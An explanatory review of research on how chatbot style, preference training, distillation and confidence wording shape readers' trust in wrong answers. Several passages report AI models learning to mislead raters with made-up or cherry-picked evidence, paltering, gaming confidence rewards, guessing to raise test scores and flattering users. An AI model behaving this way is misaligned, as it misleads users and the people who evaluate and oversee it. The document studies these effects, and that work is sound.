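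Specific writing habits change between generations of models. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, by having it write abstracts for 100 titles. It used words that had marked the output of 2024 models, such as the Korean for "explore", less often than those models did. But a verb meaning "to be confirmed" appeared in 33% of its abstracts, compared with 21% of real abstracts from 2026, and one meaning "to establish" or "elucidate" appeared in 35%, compared with 14%. The model had titles but no data, so it used these verbs as part of the style of an abstract, without having confirmed or established anything.

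People who use a model to edit their own writing can end up sounding like experts too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with a model had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and more nouns and adjectives. Even when asked for minimal edits, models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns, along with much of the first-person experience that the writers had used as evidence. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that models often removed references when asked to improve scientific prose. These edits make a text harder to check, though it sounds at least as expert as the original.

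A requested genre can also change what a model says. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between countries on questions such as which is more democratic or has "better vibes". The choice was for a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. A model's choices differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two settings.

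### Copying a stronger model

A model can also learn an expert voice from another model's answers. In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the copies were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own copies, with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). About 70 crowdworkers compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated around 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

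Tests of factual knowledge gave a very different picture:

| | Before copying | After copying | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Factual questions answered correctly (13-billion-parameter model) | 20% | 15% | 31% |

The models that imitated ChatGPT had picked up its lists and confident tone, but they answered fewer factual questions correctly than they had before learning to imitate it. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine learning technique with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but every difference on the list was wrong. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors.

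A model trained to copy another model's answers can learn facts as well as style if the examples contain enough of the relevant facts. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model only on short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT, its score on that kind of question rose from 20% to 27%.

Developers have since made this method, known as distillation, much more effective by training small models on a stronger model's written-out reasoning. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared six models distilled from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with the same models before distillation. Average accuracy on reasoning tasks rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, so the distilled models had learned more than R1's style.

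The student models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also picked up its habit of reasoning at length. DeepSeek-R1 tends to write more reasoning for problems that take people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. For the students, that correlation fell from 0.53 before distillation to 0.34 afterwards, and they wrote about 2.4 times as much per correct answer, more or less regardless of the problem. The first half of the paper's title is a Chinese idiom about someone who copies the elegant walk of the people of Handan and forgets how to walk normally. A long chain of reasoning from a student is therefore weaker evidence of a hard problem carefully solved than one from the teacher.

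Missing facts remain a problem. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that learning a teacher's reasoning patterns made a model answer correctly more often, but the model could solve problems previously beyond its ability only if the training also added new knowledge. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), which examined cases where distillation made models worse, found that student models invented answers to questions requiring factual recall because they had acquired the teacher's overconfidence without the facts to justify it. The 2023 result is therefore outdated as a general conclusion about copying, but it still describes what happens when a small model learns to answer questions beyond its knowledge.

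### What human raters reward

Most chatbots also go through preference training. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual way to turn two scores, a and b, into a prediction is the Bradley–Terry model:

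P(A beats B) = σ(a − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance.

The scores reflect whatever swayed the raters. A high score mostly means that an answer is right if raters can check it, but otherwise it may mean that the answer is long, tidy and confidently worded. Training will then push the chatbot towards those qualities as strongly as it would towards being right.

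Public rankings of chatbots have the same weakness. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), who worked on the site, tried to separate style from substance in *Does Style Matter?* by adding a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γ · style difference).

The coefficient γ measures how strongly voters respond to style. Suppose chatbot A is slightly worse in substance, so that a − b = −0.2, but its more elaborate presentation adds 0.5. A would win 45% of the votes if both chatbots presented their answers equally well, but its presentation raises that share to σ(0.3), or 57%. A ranking without the style term would therefore put the worse chatbot first.

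Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang measured the length of the answers and their use of headings, bold type and lists. Length mattered most by far. Once they controlled for style, small models such as GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. The correction may go too far, because a longer answer sometimes wins by containing more useful information. It may also miss some effects of style, since a short, unformatted answer can still sound like a consultant's opinion.

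Votes show what people like, but they don't show whether it misled them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people only a few minutes to judge whether each of a model's answers was correct, on questions about a long passage and on programming problems. After RLHF, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

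The models had become better at defending wrong answers. On the reading questions, they made up or cherry-picked evidence and built more consistent arguments for false conclusions. On the programming tasks, they wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests a hurried person would try. Nobody had instructed them to mislead. Training rewarded them for winning approval, and a rater with only three minutes approves of a persuasive mistake as much as a correct answer.

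Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at a related effect in *Machine Bullshit*. They use "bullshit" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for speech that is indifferent to truth, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Their "bullshit index" compares what a model claims with an estimate of what it believes, which they take from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers:

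index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

A model scores near 0 if it always says what it believes or always says the opposite, and near 1 if its claims are unrelated to its beliefs.

RLHF raised the index. In one test, a chatbot acting as a shopping assistant became more likely after the training to claim that a product had the feature a customer wanted, even when it had no information either way. Liang and colleagues also found more empty rhetoric and more paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. A chatbot with the same habits, writing in a clinical style, could reassure a patient about their liver without evidence.

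Both experiments used this training on small models that are now well behind the best. They show that optimising for approval can have this effect, but not how large it is in a current chatbot, whose developers may use more careful raters and many other kinds of training.

An objective test of correctness does not completely remove the problem either. Developers can automatically reward a model when its final answer to a mathematical problem is right, without relying on a rater's taste. But if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive no reward, the model does better on average by guessing, even when the guess has only a 10% chance of being right. *Distillation Traps and Guards* traces the overconfidence of its teacher models to this type of training.

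### When a model does the marking

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often have another model compare the answers. An automated judge isn't affected by fatigue and may draw on more knowledge than a crowdworker has, but style can sway its ratings too. When Gudibande and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same comparisons as their human raters, its ratings followed the same trends as theirs.

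*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that automated judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy or safety, and that their preferences poorly predicted how models did on direct tests of knowledge. One of the study's methods was to have a model rewrite answers in a different style, for instance as concisely as possible, with instructions to keep the meaning and any factual errors unchanged.

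In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) added fake references to answers and found that language models acting as judges often switched their preference to the answer with the references. The invented trial in the paracetamol abstract might sway such a judge for much the same reason it sways a reader. If a developer then used the judge's verdicts for preference training, the next chatbot would learn to cite more such trials.

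These judges date from 2024. Better ones can look up a reference before giving credit for it, if the developer sets them up to.

### Passing text from model to model

Models increasingly summarise text that other models have written, so they may reword a claim several times before anyone reads it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, simulated this by giving a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and asking it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 100 rounds.

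One experiment used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight that had the same factual content but ranged in wording from very tentative ("remains speculative") to absurdly certain ("mathematical fact"). The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, while the model's versions all scored close to 4.4. The hedged texts became more assertive, by up to 1.8 points, and the most assertive became less so, by up to 2.6. The model replaced each text's level of confidence with its own moderate one.

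About 200 people then read either original texts or versions that had gone through the chain. On a 7-point scale, they rated the processed version of a hedged text 0.64 points more credible and 1.04 points more convincing than the original. For an assertive text, the increases were 0.90 and 0.52 points. People who read the processed versions were no more willing to use sweeteners than those who read the originals.

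This is weaker evidence of deception than it may seem. The originals were deliberately extreme, and readers could reasonably prefer a moderate statement to a claim of "mathematical fact". The higher rating for the originally hedged text is more troubling, because if the evidence was speculative, the chain had removed a warning that readers needed. The experiment also used only one model and far more rounds than most text goes through, although much of the change came early.

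In a second experiment, a news article about a plan to renovate public libraries shrank from 195 words to about 50. The name of the city always survived, but hedges, quotations and percentages mostly vanished within a few rounds. People who read the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the final version. Only 1% of the people who read the final version could identify the councillor who had voted against the plan and warned that it would probably go over budget.

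## Does a model's tone match how often it is right?

A chatbot can leave out a needed warning even when it answers a question directly, because the confidence in its wording doesn't have to match its chance of being right. Three quantities can come apart:

- Internal confidence is the probability of being right that researchers can extract from the model itself. They read it from the token probabilities, or they ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.
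- Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds, from "I'm only guessing" to "definitely".
- Perceived confidence is how likely a reader thinks the answer is to be right.

Suppose someone asks a model 20 times for the maximum daily dose of a rarely prescribed drug, and it says 40 mg in 12 of its answers. Its internal confidence in that dose is about 60%. If it writes "The maximum is 40 mg a day", the wording expresses more confidence than that, and a reader may be 90% sure. "Probably 40 mg" may suit a confidence of 60%, but a reader who takes "probably" to mean 85% will still be too sure. Two errors can also cancel out. If the model overstates its confidence by writing "definitely", and a sceptical reader discounts that to 60%, the reader ends up about as sure as the model.

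In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages how confident various AI-written phrases sounded. Japanese speakers heard less confidence in the strongest phrases than speakers of the other six languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the weakest ones. Each language had only 7 to 10 usable raters, so some of the differences may reflect individual raters rather than their language.

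Any of the three quantities can differ from accuracy. A model that outputs 40 mg all 20 times has an internal confidence of 100%, even if the correct maximum dose is 20 mg.

Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

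ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|.

If a model gives 100 answers that sound certain, readers might be 90% sure of each. If only 60 are right, the gap between readers' confidence and the model's accuracy is 30 percentage points. If the model also gives 100 hedged answers that readers think are 50% likely to be right, and 45 are, the gap for those is 5 points. The average gap over all 200 answers is then 17.5 points.

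A low error doesn't by itself make confidence useful. Someone who is 60% sure of every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time has an error of zero but no idea which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for someone who always rates the right ones higher.

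### What readers think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. They recorded each model's internal confidence in its answers to multiple-choice exam questions and short trivia questions, and had the model write an explanation for each answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's internal confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

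| | Model's internal confidence | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers of matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
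| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Readers of the ordinary explanations mostly overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The internal figures helped show which answers to doubt, but little of that information reached readers.

The choice of questions probably exaggerated the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of a model's internal confidence, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. With an ordinary mix of questions, the readers' high confidence would have been closer to the model's actual accuracy. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

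Readers' confidence rose with each increase in the length of the explanation, but they got no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Discrimination, the measure of how well readers told correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the third kind.

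The last column of the table shows what might happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. In a second experiment, participants read explanations that said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the wording matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65% and "sure" for confidence above 75%.

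This was a simulation, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. But even averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was about 20 points and discrimination was 0.65, still better than with ordinary explanations.

Knowing when to doubt the model didn't help participants find the right answer. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A patient who learns that a chatbot's answer about a dose is uncertain still doesn't know the right dose, but has a reason to ring a pharmacist.

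Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound surer than they should. Preference training may favour convincing explanations. Also, once the model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

### Can a model put its doubts into words?

Matching the wording to internal confidence is a separate task from being right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call this match faithfulness and score each claim as

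faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

Another model rates decisiveness, which is how likely the claim sounds from its wording alone, from 0 to 1. Yona, Aharoni and Geva estimated internal confidence by generating 20 more answers and counting contradictions. The flat statement about 40 mg, with a decisiveness of 1 and an internal confidence of 0.6, would score 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. Their overall score gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

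The GPT and Gemini models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on ordinary prompts because they didn't hedge at all. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, but most models gained little. The models often hedged claims they made consistently and stated less consistent ones without hedging.

Later models do somewhat better. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a revised version of the score, using a prompt designed to encourage the models to express doubt.

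The prompt came from *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which also found that improving calibration in the usual sense, matching a model's confidence to its accuracy, can make faithfulness worse. On one set of questions, two of the three calibration methods tested cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21.

A model's internal confidence isn't always a good guide either. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated measure, with an average error of about 11 points, and percentages the models wrote out were the worst. When some of the models answered without a list of options, the error was 54 points for token probabilities and 49 for verbal hedges. In free text, a high token probability may only mean that the phrase is common.

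Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that faithful hedging is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors. They suspect that models will never distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones reliably enough to withhold only the wrong ones. In their simulation, a model with a typical ability to make this distinction gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut that to 5% by refusing to answer when unsure, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If it hedged instead, the user would still get those answers.

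Readers get no warning from faithful wording when a model makes the same mistake every time. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, regardless of its internal confidence. Readers could then mistake a cautious tone for careful judgement, much as they might take clinical abbreviations as evidence that someone had examined a patient.

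### Training the wording to match

Mielke and colleagues introduced the term "linguistic calibration" in 2022 for wording whose confidence matches the chance of being right. Their method used a model's internal representations and a coarse confidence scale, and it dealt with single claims.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the idea to whole paragraphs. They trained Llama 2, a small model with 7 billion parameters, in four steps:

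1. The model writes many paragraphs in answer to the same open question.
2. A stronger model combines them into one paragraph and attaches a confidence to each claim according to how often it appeared. A claim found in 90% of the paragraphs might get "I am 90% sure".
3. Developers train the original model to write such paragraphs itself.
4. A simulated reader uses each new paragraph to answer a related question, giving a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the right one.

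If a paragraph leaves the reader split evenly between the right answer and a wrong one, the reward is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it confidently states the wrong answer, so that the reader gives the right one a probability of only 5%, the reward is −3.0. The vague paragraph still scores worse than one that leaves the reader 95% confident in the right answer, which gets −0.05.

Human readers' estimates were much better calibrated with this model than with one trained only to be correct, and it was at least as accurate. The improvement carried over to biographies, which it was not trained on. But phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence" appear throughout and make the prose laborious. Band and colleagues think the model's biographies were more accurate partly because their claims were less precise.

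Most of the newer methods train the model to state a number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model give a confidence q with its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.20. If it says 60%, it earns 0.84 or −0.36, an average of 0.36. No other value of q does better.

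A logarithmic penalty, unlike the squared one, can reward a model for giving an answer that is sure to be wrong. If a model has a 50% chance of being right and reports that confidence, it scores an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 under the logarithmic penalty. It would score 0 by giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. Under the squared penalty, reporting 50% confidence scores an average of 0.25, so the wrong answer scores lower.

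*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same squared formula by averaging over hypothetical users with different risk tolerances. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence a model states while still reasoning. Models can exploit some variants of these rewards, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports such "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets.

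Liu, Caciularu and colleagues separate scoring confidence from expressing it in natural language. They first train a model to give each sentence a score that matches its internal confidence, with extra reward when it also correctly predicts how good that match is. A second model then rewrites the text, choosing hedges to fit the scores, the audience and the conventions of the field.

The faithfulness of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.60 to 0.84 after the first stage and was still 0.82 after the rewriting. A Qwen model of the same size went from 0.54 to 0.83, but ended at 0.51 when Liu and colleagues left out the extra reward. Human raters found the rewritten hedges more natural and helpful than those of an earlier method in at least 95% of comparisons.

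After training, the small models were more faithful than Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning their wording was a better guide to when they were unsure, but they were much less accurate. The trained Llama model got 41% of the answers right, and Gemini got 78%. A user who just needs the right dose may therefore be better off with Gemini.

### Tests that reward guessing

Training a model to admit doubt can lower its score on popular tests. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam. They argue that some false statements arise in pretraining because a model can't always distinguish them from facts, and that such statements persist because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

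Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits it doesn't know the rest and, on average, 70 if it guesses. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would lower its average score to 60 + 10 − 30 = 40. Training that rewards only correct final answers also encourages guessing.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives examples of tests with this problem. MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two widely used multiple-choice exams, have no "I don't know" option. WildBench, which grades replies to real users, gives partial credit for uncertainty, but under its guidelines "I don't know" can still score lower than a fair answer with minor made-up details.

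Kalai and colleagues want the people who run the leading tests to change the scoring, and think adding separate tests for hallucination won't be enough. Their argument explains why a developer who wants a high ranking would tolerate guessing. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from this pressure, and preference training could produce some of it.

One test that does penalise guessing is AA-Omniscience, from the firm Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, its main index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and has no penalty for refusing. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate":

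hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly.

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not all the questions it is asked. In one set of Artificial Analysis rankings, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and had an index of 43. It must have got about 24% wrong, which is nearly three quarters of the 33% it didn't answer correctly. It was near the top of the index because it knew so much. A model with about a billion parameters had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, so a model can do well on this measure without knowing much.

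The rate varies widely between models. In an earlier set of standings from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 17%, for a version of the chatbot model Grok 4.20, and the third lowest was 25%, for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Claude Fable 5.1's rate was nearly three quarters. Someone who asks about an obscure drug could therefore be much more likely to get an invented dose instead of a refusal from one chatbot than from another. The rate doesn't measure how confident the invented answers sound.

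### Writing as a doctor or a judge

Asking a model to write in a particular style could widen the gap between its internal confidence and the confidence it expresses. Court orders and scripture rarely hedge, so a model that imitates them well will sound certain whether its internal confidence is 60% or 99%. Scientific abstracts use phrases such as "may be associated with" so often that a model can include one without being unsure of anything.

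The nearest evidence comes from *MetaFaith*, where Liu and colleagues gave five models a persona as one of several ways to make their hedging more faithful. Scores rose by 0.05 at most, and for one model they didn't change. This suggests that a persona helps little, but the researchers did not compare a doctor's voice with a judge's or a friend's.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A question from a frightened parent whose child has swallowed too many tablets would meet both conditions.

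To test this directly, researchers could put the same medical questions to a model in several registers and measure accuracy and all three kinds of confidence in each. They couldn't assume that only the wording changes, because Trhlik and colleagues found that requesting a genre often also changes a model's choices.

Such a test would also need the right readers. Doctors often put a question mark before a diagnosis they only suspect, as in "?pneumonia". If a model used the mark correctly, another doctor would understand it, but a patient might take it for a typo and read the diagnosis as settled.

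## Do people believe a fluent chatbot when it is wrong?

People often accept a chatbot's wrong answers, especially when they know little about the subject and aren't told the right answer afterwards. Several large experiments from 2026 support this. How much the writing style contributes is much less clear, because the answer also contains a definite claim, usually reasons for it, and often a response to what the user just said.

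### Giving up on "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants received six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave a question blank or say they didn't know. Little text online mentions such details, so the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often got most of them right. The experiments therefore show how people respond to bad advice but don't measure how common it is.

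In the first experiment, people without a chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult one declined only 6%. When Marcoccia and colleagues repeated this with recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries do in search results. People who saw it declined 1% of the questions, and those who didn't declined 35%.

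The advice also made people less accurate. When no money was at stake, they were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it, so some must have abandoned answers they would have got right on their own. Yet their average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. People who wrote "I don't know" can't explain this gap, though they probably lowered the average without AI. They gave 17% of the responses without AI, and even if they all reported zero confidence, the others averaged only about 36.

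Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. When every question reminded them of this, people with access to AI declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%. They also asked for advice less often and were right 16% of the time instead of 11%. They could resist the advice to some extent when they had a reason to, but they still answered far more often than was in their interest.

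Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who see a fluent answer need less knowledge to feel ready to reply. Their data fit this idea but don't test it, because they compared AI advice with no advice. A one-word answer from any source might have had a similar effect.

### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. They gave students 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student. The researchers warned the students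 that the adviser might not always be correct.

The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, told the right answers along the way | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct, told the right answers along the way | 67% | 21% |
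| Student sure and correct, not told | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, and used a question on which each student had little confidence. Jones and colleagues estimate that someone with confidence c in their answer would have switched anyway, by chance, (1 − c)/2 of the time, or about 40% for these students. The last two rows come from a third experiment, with 420 students in all. It used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the assistant always argued for a false answer.

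Students who learned the right answer after each conversation relied less on an assistant with a bad record. Without that feedback, a bad record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. In the second experiment, the students rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, but they went along with it just as much. They seem to have started with high trust and withdrawn it only when someone showed them the errors. People who ask a chatbot about diet or history may wait years for such feedback, or never get it.

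In the third experiment, half the students had no conversation and saw only a line that gave the assistant's answer as the correct one. On the fifth question, this line persuaded 17% of students, while conversations persuaded 42%. So students were responding to more than the presence of an answer, but a conversation adds several things at once, including reasons, length, fluent prose and replies to objections.

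Conversation also helped students tell good advice from bad, though it misled some of them. Among those who got no feedback and disagreed with the assistant during the first four rounds, 81% came to agree when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Among those given only hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Conversation therefore raised agreement with right answers by 56 percentage points and with wrong answers by 16.

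Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and it involved questions on which the students already had firm views. Across all their experiments, being right gave the models little or no advantage when people were 50% sure of their first answer. When people were 90% sure, the advantage was about 17 percentage points, mainly because people who were confident and correct were hard to mislead. An argument seems to help people judge a claim only if they know enough to find fault with the argument.

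### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against one. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects, even though an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

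People who heard the model argue for a theory rated the strength of its arguments at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 among people who heard it argue against the theory. The first group also found the model more collaborative and said it gave them more new information. This may have little to do with style, since participants already found the theories somewhat plausible, and the model agreed with the first group and contradicted the second.

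Costello and colleagues then told the standard model to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to promote a theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its ability to argue against one hardly changed. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. But its effect also shrank in the conversations where it did promote the theory. The instruction was about accuracy rather than style, so the model presumably wrote about as fluently as before. If so, much of its power to mislead had come from what it offered as evidence.

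A model can mislead people without making many false claims. Most of GPT-4o's claims in favour of the theories were accurate in all three experiments that used it, and it often persuaded by paltering, or misleading with true facts. More false claims did not make a model more persuasive. In a fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points with 41% of its claims false, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16 points with 89% false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead of promoting them as instructed, which lowered belief by 14 points.

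Several results suggest that people aren't simply gullible. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a model later corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the case against it and rose by at most 9 points after the case for it. People may want better evidence before saying something in public than before believing it.

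All the participants were undecided at the start, like someone who has heard the false claim that 8 grams of paracetamol is safe, isn't sure, and asks a chatbot. The experiments therefore don't show that a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic.

### Chatty voices and formal ones

The communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people considered a chatbot's false health information more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Liao and Sundar told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and got a false answer in a more or less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

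Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational tone weakens the common prejudice that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that a chatbot's reply seems tailored to the person because it responds to their exact question. But every answer in the experiment was wrong, so we can't tell whether the chatty version would have raised trust in correct answers as much.

The experiment also tested ways of encouraging people to check. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button to continue, some could click one if they wished, and the rest had none of these. The icon alone had no effect. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half did when clicking was optional. Those who chose to click may already have had doubts, so what they found may not explain the whole drop in their trust.

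Other studies of friendliness have had mixed results. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to believe its made-up claims. Jones and colleagues found that models succeeded more often in conversations where they flattered the other person. Flattery wasn't assigned at random, so the models may have flattered people who were already starting to agree, although flattery in a model's first message also predicted success. Chattiness, politeness and flattery are different enough that these results needn't conflict. A polite "I may have misunderstood you" could make a reader more careful, but flattery such as "What a perceptive question" probably wouldn't.

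A formal voice can also raise trust in correct advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a study of ASHAs, community health workers in India, who used chatbots with different social styles. On straightforward questions, they followed 84.7% of the correct advice and 58.7% of the incorrect advice overall. With "Health-Dept-Bot", which wrote in a formal, bureaucratic style, they followed 90.5% of the correct advice and only 9.1% of the incorrect advice. The paper suggests that this style slowed the workers down because it stood out from ordinary conversation. The bot's name also suggests a government department, so the workers may have been responding to the apparent source of the advice as well as its style.

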